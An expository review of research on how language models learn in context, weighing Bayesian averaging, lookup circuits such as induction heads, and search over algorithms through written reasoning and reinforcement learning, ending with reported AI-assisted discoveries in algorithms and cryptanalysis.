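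A separate experiment used data for which the exact average can be calculated, since no one can calculate the true Solomonoff predictions for comparison. In these sequences, the next symbol depends on a varying number of the symbols before it, according to a hidden tree of rules. An algorithm called context tree weighting calculates the Bayesian average over all such trees. The largest transformer, trained on such data, matched the algorithm's performance, and the two sets of predictions overlapped in a plotted example.

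Transformers trained solely on random programs gained only a little accuracy on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Transformers trained and evaluated on the same type of data also failed when the sequences grew from 256 symbols to 1,024. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks share the universality of Solomonoff induction, and these results give little reason to think they do.

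### Whether averaging over programs is a form of search

Exact Solomonoff induction is impossible to compute because there are infinitely many programs, and no general method can identify in advance which ones will run forever without printing anything more. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a stronger result by the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg that no computable approximation can have any of the method's optimality properties.

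Limiting the programs' length and running time makes the sum finite, but it is still large. There are about 2.2 trillion binary strings of up to 40 bits. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that the naive approach would need a network wide enough to run many programs in parallel, with as many layers as the programs have steps, although reusable shortcuts could reduce the depth.

A real network therefore has to leave out nearly all programs, and the dispute is about how it does so. It might run some promising programs, drop those that fail and build variants of the others. That would be algorithm search, even if the network finished by averaging over the programs that remained. Alternatively, training might have fixed a short list of programs, and the network would average over those.

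Or the network might not run any programs. Context tree weighting averages over a huge number of trees, but after each symbol it updates only the few nodes that match the recent context. Similarly, the counts of heads and tails are enough to average over every possible bias of a coin. If the outputs of programs have enough regularity of this kind, training can teach the network to compute a prediction directly from the sequence.

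The predictions that minimize the loss are averages over the training tasks, and a search is one way to approximate them. Proponents of averaging are right that the objective doesn't require a search, but their derivation doesn't rule one out. The two views conflict only over what the network computes when the full sum over tasks is too large to evaluate.

*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) found that every network's predictions got worse on sequences longer than those in training, which the paper calls a signature of learned amortized inference. A system that tested candidate algorithms against the data should grow more certain as the data accumulate. The transformers in Grau-Moya and colleagues' experiments also did worse on longer sequences, but transformers often handle unfamiliar positions badly whatever they are computing, so these failures are weak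 evidence that models average over their training tasks.

### Small training errors and rare tasks

Real training stops short of the minimum. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, work out what happens when a network's average loss exceeds the best possible value by at most η bits per sequence. They measure error by squaring the difference between the predicted and true probabilities of each symbol and adding up the results over the whole sequence. For a task with prior weight w, they prove that

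$$\text{total error}\;\le\;1.10\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w}+\frac{\eta}{w}\right).$$

The first term in the bracket comes from having to learn which task it is, and it applies even to the exact average. The second comes from imperfect training. Suppose η is 0.01 bits. The bracket is then 1 + 0.02 = 1.02 for a task that makes up half of the training data, and 20 + 10,486, or about 10,506, for a task with weight 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. But if each task comes up as often as it did in training, the average excess over the exact Bayesian predictor is at most 0.69η, or 0.007.

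A network's loss can be close to optimal on average but much worse in rare cases. For example, a network might match the exact average over tasks everywhere except after one particular opening, which begins one in 2²⁰ training sequences. After that opening, it gives 0 and 1 equal chances for the next 10,485 symbols. Each of these guesses adds at most one bit of loss when the opening occurs, so together they add less than 0.01 bits to the average loss per sequence. Correcting them would barely reduce the training loss, but a user whose task begins with that opening would get all 10,485 guesses.

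Li and Teng prove that errors this large, up to a constant factor, can occur on infinitely many tasks. They construct predictors that make these errors but do not show that gradient descent produces such predictors. A trained network uses the same weights for many tasks, so some of what it learns from common tasks presumably helps with rare ones.

The theory predicts that a model can score very well on average but fail badly on a rare task, even one that exact averaging would learn with 20 bits of extra loss. This weakens the evidence from counterfactual tasks such as arithmetic in base nine, because a model that averages over tasks with a small training error could do as badly on them as a model that relies on recall.

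The bound also implies that training more on the rare task should help. If developers devote 1% of the training sequences to it and training again ends within 0.01 bits of the minimum, the bracket falls from 10,506 to 6.6 + 1 = 7.6. Training on related tasks can also help. The bound averaged over a family of tasks depends on the weight of the whole family, so a model may do well on most straight lines even if each one is rare.

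### Tests of Bayesian consistency

Nobody can calculate the exact average for a pretrained language model, because nobody knows the tasks or their weights. Researchers can still check for properties that a Bayesian learner must have. For example, they can show a model 50 coin tosses and record the probability it assigns to heads on the next one. They then let the model generate more tosses, record the probability it assigns to heads after those, and average this second probability over many repetitions. The model has received no new information, so the average should equal the first probability. This is the martingale property, and any Bayesian learner has it if it treats the tosses as exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

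Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, ran such tests on Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all of which date from 2023 or earlier. When the models saw 50 tosses and generated 25 more, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, though GPT-4 mainly did not. Departures were more common with 100 generated tosses. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly departed from the property in the main experiment, and GPT-3.5 deviated from the Bayesian predictor in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a version of the test written in words, about patients with a symptom and a disease.

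Falck and colleagues also measured how fast a model's uncertainty shrinks as it receives more data. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, uncertainty shrank more slowly than Bayesian learning implies. They concluded that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

Falck and colleagues give part of the answer to this in their paper. They accept that a general-purpose model can only approximate Bayesian learning, and that small lapses accumulate as it generates more data. If a model has a 1% chance of a lapse at each step, the chance of at least one is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. This could explain the drift in the long runs. It explains the bell-curve results less convincingly, which came from runs of 50 steps, because the researchers designed their checks to tolerate occasional lapses.

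They also suggest that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the largest GPT-3 on coin tosses. Instruction tuning changes the objective, so the derivation from log loss no longer applies directly. Long lists of random numbers are also presumably rare in web text, so by Li and Teng's argument, a model could be close to the Bayesian average over its training data overall but far from it on these prompts.

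The most serious objection is that language models do not treat a list of coin tosses as exchangeable, meaning that its order makes no difference. But order matters in most documents, so a model that averages over kinds of document should be sensitive to order in a list of tosses as well. Order also matters in Xie and colleagues' theory, because a hidden Markov model does not treat the examples in a prompt as exchangeable. In their experiments, reordering the same four examples changed a small transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40%, though imperfect training may account for some of that. On this reading, Falck and colleagues refuted the claim that language models treat such data as independent draws, but not the claim that the models average over tasks.

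This defence makes the averaging view much harder to test. If the prior can include any kind of document, some prior will fit almost any pattern of predictions, and a failed consistency check only shows that the researchers assumed the wrong prior. The view makes firm predictions when the tasks and their weights are known in advance, as in Wakayama and Suzuki's experiments, but no one knows these for a model trained on web text.

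## The case that models look up and copy from the prompt

Researchers who trace few-shot answers through a network's components often find that the network matches and copies parts of the prompt. On the lookup view, most in-context learning is little more than this. To label a new sentence, the model finds similar examples earlier in the prompt and copies their labels, so it doesn't need to run a learning algorithm or choose between several. Its predictions may still come close to a Bayesian average, because the averaging view describes only the output, not the steps that produce it.

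### Induction heads

An attention head picks out positions by comparing vectors. The current position supplies a query, and every earlier position supplies a key and a value. The better a key matches the query, the more of that position's value the head copies.

Elhage and colleagues found that two heads in different layers can work together to continue a repeated pattern, such as predicting "Dursley" after "Mrs" when "Mrs Dursley" appeared earlier in the text.

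1. A head in an early layer copies information about each token into the next position. The position of "Dursley" now also records that "Mrs" came before it.
2. At the second "Mrs", a head in a later layer compares the current token with these records, finds the match at "Dursley" and copies that word, which raises its probability as the next token.

The second of these is an induction head. Its rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training, and takes up very little of the network. It is the kind of compact general procedure that the storage argument predicts, though it isn't a search. (In small transformers trained on Markov chains, induction heads are also the solution that carries over to new chains.)

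Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads account for most in-context learning. They studied 34 transformers and measured how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Early in training, this difference jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 (a nat is a factor of 2.7 in probability), and induction heads formed during the same short period. One-layer models, which cannot normally form these heads, showed no jump until the researchers changed the architecture so that one layer could form them. In small models without feed-forward blocks, removing the induction heads removed almost all of the in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational.

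Some induction heads match by meaning. Olsson and colleagues found one in a model with 13 billion weights that handled lines such as "July lion: 0" and "purple snake: 2", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon of a new line, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. It also copied random sequences word for word. They compare this behaviour to a nearest-neighbour algorithm, which gives a new case the answer of the most similar old one. Heads can match just as loosely in ordinary prose. In an example from *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026), the word "sergeant" after "said the" comes from a differently worded phrase hundreds of tokens earlier.

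### Function vectors

Copying from the prompt cannot explain every few-shot answer. Given hot→cold, tall→short and big→?, a model can answer "small", which appears nowhere in the examples. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for where the network represents the task itself.

They ran a model on many prompts for one task, such as giving a word's opposite, and averaged each head's output at the final token. Next they shuffled the answers in the prompts, which hid the task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its earlier average. In GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, they took the ten heads out of 448 that did most to restore the correct answers. The sum of those heads' average outputs is the function vector. (A task vector serves the same purpose, but as *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*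 (2026) explains, researchers take it directly from the residual stream and not from selected heads.)

Adding the vector about a third of the way up the network made the model perform the task without any examples. Over six tasks, average accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8% to 84% in the 70-billion-weight Llama 2, counting only queries the model could answer with ten examples. Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect, which suggests that the layers after the point where it is added carry out the task.

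Naming a country's capital is still lookup, because the prompt identifies the relation and the weights supply the stored fact. Putting a verb into the past tense is closer to algorithm selection, since the vector triggers a procedure that works on many inputs. Todd and colleagues also triggered combined tasks by adding some vectors together. A search over algorithms would need to combine procedures in this way, but here the researchers, not the model, chose the combination.

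*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with up to seven billion weights. Disabling induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, at least in models with more than a billion weights. Disabling function-vector heads while sparing induction heads reduced it substantially. Olsson and colleagues had measured the drop in loss over a long text, which in most models depended more on induction heads, so their results are weaker evidence about few-shot tasks than they first appeared. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads behave as induction heads early in training and change later, while none changed in the opposite direction.

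### Random and flipped labels

Other experiments changed the labels in the prompt to test whether models use them. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave six language models, including GPT-3, sixteen examples from each of up to 26 datasets and replaced the correct labels with random ones from the same label set. Accuracy fell by only 0 to 5 points in nearly all cases. Replacing the example sentences with unrelated text usually lowered accuracy more, and so did replacing the labels with random English words when the model had to predict the label directly. Min and colleagues concluded that if learning means picking up the link between inputs and labels, these models do not learn new tasks at test time.

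This result contradicts the idea that models copy the label of the most similar example, because a model that did so would do badly with random labels. The models must instead have used another form of lookup, relying on associations from training, such as the one between praise and the word "positive", and using the prompt to identify the topic, the format and the available answers. Some results differed from the average, with random labels lowering GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points on one set of financial news.

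Larger models depend more on how the prompt pairs inputs with labels. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped every label in the prompt, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative" and vice versa, but scored the answers against the true labels. Small models barely changed their answers. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it followed the flipped labels more than three quarters of the time. Large models also lost little accuracy when the labels were "foo" and "bar", although nothing in training links those words to sentiment.

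Later work on smaller models shows a mixture of the two behaviours. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave an eight-billion-parameter Llama model eight examples with flipped labels, and its accuracy on two sentiment datasets fell from over 90% to about 48%. At that accuracy, the model follows neither the usual meanings nor the new ones consistently. Eight examples may be too few, because in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) a language model learned flipped labels but needed many more examples to do so than to adopt a persona.

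The set of labels in the prompt can override an answer the network has already computed. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six small models eight descriptions that were all labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. The models rated "dog" above "cat" at most 12% of the time. In one model, the middle layers favoured "dog" almost every time before later layers reversed this. When the labels were a mix of five nonsense words, those words together received 42 to 67% of the probability and "dog" received less than 0.2%.

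Liu calls this retrieval from the prompt's vocabulary. Liu also considers it inconsistent with Xie and colleagues' Bayesian theory, but that claim is too strong. In most documents with a list of labelled items, the next label repeats an earlier one, so a model that averages over kinds of document should also avoid "dog". Eight "cat" labels in a row are also good evidence that the task's answer is always "cat", as Liu acknowledges.

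### A circuit for labelling sentences

When a model labels new sentences correctly with "foo" and "bar", it must have taken the mapping from the prompt. Gao and Gao traced how the base versions of Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which had no instruction tuning, do this. Their main prompts have two classes, arbitrary labels and up to twelve examples. One of the shorter prompts has four examples: a sentence about an omelet (foo), praise for a film (bar), praise for something to read (bar) and a sentence about pancakes (foo). It ends with a sentence about a steak, followed by an arrow. In Qwen, which has 36 layers, the circuit reaches the answer as follows.

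1. In layers 1 to 9, sixteen heads compare each label with the earlier ones and mark the second bar and the second foo as repeats.
2. In layers 10 to 23, about twenty writer heads copy the class of each sentence into the position of its label. The first label position now holds both "foo" and "food", and the second holds "bar" and "praise".
3. In layers 20 to 23, other heads collect the repeat marks at the final arrow. This signal acts as a gate. It draws the attention of later heads away from the first token of the prompt, where they put whatever attention they are not using.
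4. In layers 22 and 23, two heads write a code for the class of the new sentence, food, at the arrow.
5. In the upper layers, about ninety reader heads match this code against the stored classes and copy foo from the omelet and pancake examples.
6. About two dozen other heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, push against the most recent label. Here that label is foo, the correct answer, so the readers have to outweigh them. The last layers then turn the result into a higher probability for foo.

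The attention heads that read from the prompt are induction heads that match on a class instead of a token. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) had already found that information about a sentence ends up at its label, even when the label is wrong.

### Evidence from twin prompts

To test each step, Gao and Gao built pairs of prompts whose tokens are identical except in one place. They ran the model on both, moved selected activations from one run into the other, and recorded how the margin changed. The margin is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. At a margin of 2 nats, the model gives the correct label about seven times the probability of the other.

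Two kinds of twin separate the label from the class. One swaps foo and bar throughout the prompt. The other replaces one example's sentence with a sentence from the other class and keeps the labels the same. The table shows how much Qwen's margin changes with the whole twin, and with moving only the keys or only the values that eight of the readers use at the label positions.

| Difference between the twins | Whole twin | Keys only | Values only |
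|---|---|---|---|
| Labels exchanged | −7.18 | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| One sentence from the other class | −2.87 | −0.55 | +0.10 |

The label's identity affects the answer through the attention values, and the sentence's class affects it through the keys, as a lookup requires. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class and length changed the margin by only 0.08 nats, so the answer here depends on the sentence's class rather than its particular wording.

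Gao and Gao then measured how much of the effect of changing an example's class passes through the readers. On new prompts with invented words as labels, switching one example's sentence to the other class lowered Qwen's margin by 1.80 nats. Copying in only the outputs of twenty readers from the switched prompt lowered it by 1.08 nats, or 60% as much. The corresponding twenty heads accounted for the whole effect in SmolLM3 and about half of it in Llama. No single reader is essential, because no head adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer directly. Removing twenty readers together lowered Qwen's margin by 0.74 nats, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers did not lower it. Removing 24 brakes nearly tripled the margin and left the model biased towards the latest label.

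The gate also shows up in behaviour. Qwen gave the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60 to 80% with two, and 96% with six. Replacing the second "bar" and the second "foo" in the steak prompt with two new words leaves no repeated labels. Across thirty pairs of prompts like this, removing the repeats raised the share of one reader's attention on the first token from 21% to 91%.

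Gao and Gao also tested whether the circuit alone can produce the answer. At the final position in Qwen, they kept the late feed-forward blocks and 189 of the 1,152 heads, and replaced the other heads' outputs with outputs from a different prompt. The margin rose above its normal level because many of the replaced heads had been lowering it. Keeping a random set of the same size removed most or all of the margin. The label positions ran normally, so this test covers how the model reads the stored classes but not how it writes them.

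The circuit helps explain the flipped-label results. When the labels are words like "animal" and "food", both the examples and the meanings of the words affect the answer. Across four such pairs of concepts, Qwen3-4B had a margin of 5.40 nats with the natural labels and 0.35 with the labels flipped. Half the sum of these margins, 2.87, is the effect of the examples, and half the difference, 2.52, is the effect of the words' meanings. The two effects oppose each other when the labels are flipped, and they nearly cancel. Across Qwen models from 0.6 to 8 billion weights, both effects grow, but the effect of the examples grows faster, so the flipped-label margin rises from −0.03 to 1.05. The smallest model already has all the components, so larger models do not need a new mechanism to follow flipped labels.

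### How far the circuit reaches

The mapping from food to foo is new to the model, so at least part of it must come from the prompt. But the model uses the same procedure to acquire the mapping for every prompt. Gao and Gao found no step that resembles fitting a rule or following a gradient, and no part of the circuit generates a candidate procedure and then revises it. The gate does determine whether the circuit reads the labels or ignores them, which is a very limited form of selection.

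A small experiment links this to diverse training. Gao and Gao trained a transformer with 3.4 million weights from scratch on prompts whose labels changed every time, so it could not memorise the mappings. It learned to store classes at label positions and read them back. A gate appeared only when the training data also contained prompts with non-repeating labels on which lookup gave the wrong answer. Here, training on a very large number of different mappings produced a lookup, which was all the task required.

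The account becomes less precise on longer prompts. Gao and Gao fitted a formula for the share of attention that a reader gives to the matching labels. If n of the N labels match, the formula is

$$m=\frac{n\,e^{L}}{n\,e^{L}+(N-n)+C},$$

where L measures how strongly the head prefers a match and C stands for the attention that goes elsewhere. The formula fitted most heads well on prompts with twelve examples, and it also predicted their attention when each class had only one example. With eighteen examples, its median error was 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama, about twice the limit that Gao and Gao had set in advance. For illustration, a head with e^L = 2 and C = 42 should raise its share from 20% with six matches out of twelve to 26% with nine out of eighteen. One actual reader gave 18% of its attention to six matching labels and 19% to nine. A Bayesian averager becomes more confident with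 each consistent example, and readers with a fixed amount of attention to share out cannot supply that extra confidence by themselves, though later layers might.

The circuit also works only with classes that the network already represents. When the label depended on the third letter of a word, on parity or on a rule about digits, the models never learned the mapping, however many examples the prompt held. When Gao and Gao manually wrote a class signal into the label positions and the final position of parity prompts, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%, because the lookup now had something to match. A search with "take the third letter" among its building blocks could have found that rule from the examples. Models that read whole tokens have trouble with individual letters, but these models failed on the digit rules too. The failures are therefore some evidence against a general search within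 a single forward pass, at least in models of this size.

Lookup is also the obvious method for the task Gao and Gao chose. The classes are familiar, the labels are arbitrary and the right answer is always in the prompt, so searching over algorithms would not improve the result. Their account doesn't cover instructions, long tasks, prompts with many classes or models with more than eight billion parameters. Many few-shot prompts ask for an answer that no example contains. Given 1→3, 2→5, 3→7, 4→?, a circuit that copies labels can return 3, 5 or 7 but not 9. A model that answers 9 has either recalled the sequence from training or calculated the value, and a circuit for labelling sentences doesn't explain how it would do the calculation. Wei and colleagues report that sufficiently large models can even learn linear classification from examples with arbitrary labels. In that task, the inputs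 are lists of numbers and the correct label depends on a weighted sum. Copying from similar examples could get some cases right, but a model that does well on all of them probably has to estimate the weights in the sum.

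## The case that search happens in written reasoning

The models that Gao and Gao studied never learned a labelling rule that depended on the third letter of a word, because a single forward pass did not supply the class required for the lookup. A model that writes before it answers can instead spell out each word, note the third letter and compare its notes with the labels. On the fourth view, search over algorithms happens in this kind of text. Each forward pass does something simple, such as recalling a rule or checking a sum, and the text carries the state of the search from one pass to the next.

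Given the prompt 1→2, 2→12, 3→6, 4→14, 5→?, a model might write that doubling fits the first and third examples but fails on the second, where it gives 4 instead of 12. It might then notice that both even inputs go up by ten, conclude that only odd inputs are doubled, and answer 10. The text contains a candidate algorithm, a test against the examples and a revision based on the result, which are the three parts of a search over algorithms. The rejected candidate also appears in the text, so finding it doesn't require examining the model's activations.

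### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Suppose five cups stand in a row and a prompt lists a series of swaps. To find which cup ends up leftmost, a network could use one layer per swap, but a 96-layer network could then handle only 96 swaps. It could handle more by combining the swaps in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on, which takes about 10 rounds for a thousand swaps and 20 for a million. Because the number of layers is fixed, a long enough list would still require more rounds than the network can perform.

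The computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a formal version of this intuition. They considered transformers with a fixed number of layers, whose numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length. Without written steps, such a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which are those that circuits of constant depth can solve with a reasonable number of gates, where each gate checks whether enough of its inputs are on. The class includes multiplication and sorting, but it excludes tracking the cups if TC⁰ is smaller than another class, NC¹, as most complexity theorists believe. The theorem concerns lists of unlimited length, so it doesn't rule out a 96-layer network that can track a few hundred swaps.

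Written steps remove the obstacle. The model writes down the arrangement after each swap, so the next pass only has to read the latest arrangement and apply one more swap. Merrill and Sabharwal later showed that the benefit depends on how much the model may write. The model gains little if the number of written tokens grows with the logarithm of the prompt's length. If the number grows in proportion to the length, the model can track the cups or any other process with a fixed number of states. With any polynomial number of tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. These proofs assume idealised attention and a small change to how the network normalises its vectors. In 2024, Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved that a transformer can evaluate a circuit of T gates by writing T tokens, one for each gate.

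These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but gradient descent may not find them. The theorems also don't make a bad search efficient. If a problem has 2ⁿ candidate procedures and no clue to the right one, writing them all out takes about 2ⁿ steps. Written reasoning gives a model more time, but how much that helps depends on which candidates the model proposes.

An experiment with small transformers shows that a model can be much better at carrying out a procedure than at finding one. Kothapalli, Fatahibaarzi and colleagues (2025), in *To Think or Not to Think*, trained models of 4, 8 and 12 layers from scratch on artificial tasks. Every prompt had its own hidden four-step procedure. Each step passed four earlier tokens through a small random network to produce a new token, and the fourth new token was the answer. In one version of the training, all the examples in a prompt showed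 the intermediate tokens. The 12-layer model trained this way, when made to write out its own steps, solved about 93% of new prompts if all 39 examples showed their steps and about 18% if none did.

The model could work out a procedure from worked examples and carry it out in writing, but it could rarely reconstruct the hidden steps from inputs and answers alone, the task that would require search. Kothapalli and colleagues report that training on a mixture of examples with and without steps raised accuracy on new tasks by up to 300%, even when the prompts showed no steps.

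### Why checkable problems reward backtracking

Most published text presents finished solutions and leaves out the failed attempts, so training a model only to predict such text does little to teach it to write "that doesn't work" and start again. In reinforcement learning on checkable problems, the model writes some reasoning and an answer, a program checks the answer, and training raises the probability of the text that led to correct answers, including any failed attempts in it.

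Suppose each new approach to a problem has a 30% chance of success, and the model can recognise a right answer when it gets one. One attempt succeeds 30% of the time, and up to five attempts succeed 83% of the time. Training therefore favours text in which the model checks its result and tries something else after a failure, although the reward never mentions checking. The benefit depends on the quality of the check. If the model also accepts 20% of its wrong answers, then even unlimited attempts bring it only to

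$$\frac{0.3}{0.3+0.7\times0.2}\approx 68\%.$$

If it accepts 80% of them, the figure is 35%, hardly better than a single attempt.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported applying such training to a base model without first showing it examples of long reasoning. The model's accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent in its output during training. Word counts are a crude measure, since a model can write "wait" and then repeat itself.

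Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues (2025) looked at the behaviours themselves. They trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 7 and 8 and a target of 29, a player might try 8×3+7, get 31, and switch to 7×3+8. Under the same training, Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Qwen had already been checking its work and backtracking before the training began, and Llama had done so much less. When Gandhi and colleagues first showed Llama some examples of these behaviours, it caught up with Qwen. Examples that ended in wrong answers worked about as well as correct ones, while placeholder text of the same length did not help. Reinforcement learning thus amplified habits that were already present, and the content of the text mattered more than its length. (Whether such training also brings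 new problems within reach, or only makes existing solutions more frequent, is a separate dispute.)

### Training across several attempts

In Countdown, the model has all the information it needs from the start. In many other tasks, it has to act to find out how things work, and a failed attempt is useful only if the model learns from it in the next one. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained language models for such tasks with a method called ORBIT, described in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*.

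In ORBIT, the model plays the same instance of a game three times. Each episode starts afresh, but the hidden facts, such as the map of a maze, stay the same, and the transcript of earlier episodes stays in the prompt. The reward is the number of successful episodes. A hypothetical agent that plays each episode separately and wins 30% of the time would average 0.9 wins in three episodes. An agent that spends the first episode gathering information might win 10%, then 60%, then 70% of the time, averaging 1.4 wins. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single episodes would favor the first agent, while ORBIT favors the second.

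For each instance, the training procedure generates four complete transcripts and scores each one by its wins minus the group's average. If the four transcripts contain 0, 0, 1 and 3 wins, the average is 1 and the scores are −1, −1, 0 and +2. Training then makes everything the model wrote in the best transcript more likely and everything in the two worst less likely, with no separate signal for a clever exploratory move.

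Lin and colleagues compared the original Qwen3-8B with versions trained by ordinary reinforcement learning or by ORBIT on the same five games: rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. They tested the models on two other games. In Maze, the model sees only the squares around it, and in Mastermind it has three guesses per episode to find a hidden sequence. The last two rows of the table count the new squares each model visited in Maze after failing in every earlier episode.

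| Measure | Original model | Ordinary training | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, wins in episode 3 | 22% | 45% | 55% |
| Mastermind, wins in episode 3 | 27% | 21% | 59% |
| New squares in episode 2 | 1.64 | 4.11 | 4.69 |
| New squares in episode 3 | 0.94 | 1.27 | 1.48 |

The Mastermind result is the best evidence that training across episodes helps, because ordinary training on the same games made the model slightly worse at Mastermind. In Maze, ordinary training accounts for most of the gain in wins and about four fifths of the extra exploration in episode 2. The exploration figures also compare different sets of mazes, because each model's figure covers only the mazes it failed to solve, and a better model presumably fails on harder ones.

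A 14-billion-weight version did about as well on these two games as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with reasoning set to high. Making the ORBIT model larger helped most in the third episode. In the first, it helped only modestly, and the largest model sometimes did worse, as one would expect if it was using that episode to explore.

In one maze, the model failed twice and wrote afterwards that it had gone up and got stuck in the first episode, and that the bottom corridor had led to a loop in the second. It then took a different turn and reached the goal. Lin and colleagues stress that the model received no instruction to reflect. But its system prompt included an instruction to use information from earlier episodes to succeed faster, so the training may have taught the model to follow that instruction well.

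The model searches over routes here. Its way of learning from failure may stay the same in every maze, like the learned strategy of the bandit-playing networks. Still, the strategy carried over from word and card games to a maze, which a memorised policy for those games could not easily explain. Lin and colleagues trained on only five games and allowed only three episodes, because longer transcripts would not fit in the model's context.

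### New algorithms for old problems

The clearest cases of models finding algorithms come from computer science. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. *Linear-Time Pointer-Machine Algorithms for Path-Evaluation Problems on Trees and Graphs* recounts that David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan had found an algorithm for this problem that makes random choices and runs in linear time, meaning that its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. Without randomness, the best proven bound for algorithms that only compare the costs of links was slightly above linear, by a factor that grows so slowly it never exceeds 4 in practice.

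In November 2026, *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) solved what the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson called a huge open problem for decades. According to a statement quoted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), OpenAI's 6.2 Astra generated all of the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and the three researchers then verified, simplified and clarified them. The statement doesn't describe how the model reached those ideas, or whether it went through many rejected drafts or few.

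Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran had already designed an algorithm known to run within a constant factor of the fastest possible time, although nobody knew what that time was. Their algorithm searches all possible procedures for very small networks and keeps the best, so people had written a search over algorithms for this problem long before. If the new method also works only by comparing edge weights, the older algorithm must run in linear time too.

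AI contributions to such work vary. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), which gives fast algorithms for finding shortest routes, credits OpenAI's models with help on some proofs and on the writing. The Star's *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026) covers a case at the other extreme, the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Aaronson credits to both OpenAI and Anthropic. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with the number of variables, so refuting it means showing that faster algorithms exist.

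Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital messages. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, it reduces the expected work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computation. It worked with a researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and who mainly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas.

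HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that an attack would be possible if someone could efficiently find a certain kind of hidden symmetry, but had not settled whether this could be done for HAWK's lattice. Several copies of the model read the literature, ran calculations and exchanged messages. One copy rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, but another pursued it until it worked. If the first copy had been working alone, its mistake would have ended the search.

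A second result was a faster attack on AES, a widely used cipher that scrambles data in ten rounds. The model made the best attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster, though it is still far too slow to use. Anthropic published the written reasoning from the session that produced the central idea. In it, the model reviewed notes and criticisms left by earlier copies, proposed and rejected several mathematical transformations, then found one that removes the need to guess among 256 values. It checked this idea by proof and by computation. This closely fits the definition of algorithm search, because the candidates were parts of a procedure that the model built, tested and replaced during inference.

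The model needed prompting to start this search. In its first runs, it wrote that AES was the most-studied cipher of its kind and that there was nothing easy to find. A researcher told it that models tend to give up on such problems and need a lot of prompting, after which it rewrote its own working setup to look for new ideas. When it later drifted towards simple attacks and proposed switching to another cipher, the researcher told it to keep going. The model largely devised its own search method, but the researcher made the decision to persist.

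A cryptography blog post, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), points out that the HAWK attack uses no fundamentally new mathematics and extends well-known tools. This is only weak evidence against search, because a search over algorithms can build its candidates from familiar parts, just as "double, then add 1" combines two familiar operations. The familiar parts do suggest that recall supplied much of the material.

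### Tests of inventing methods

Few people report failed searches, so published discoveries don't show how often search fails. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave models the fixed task of inventing a method for training language models. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method recently invented by humans in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The tested models had never seen this method.

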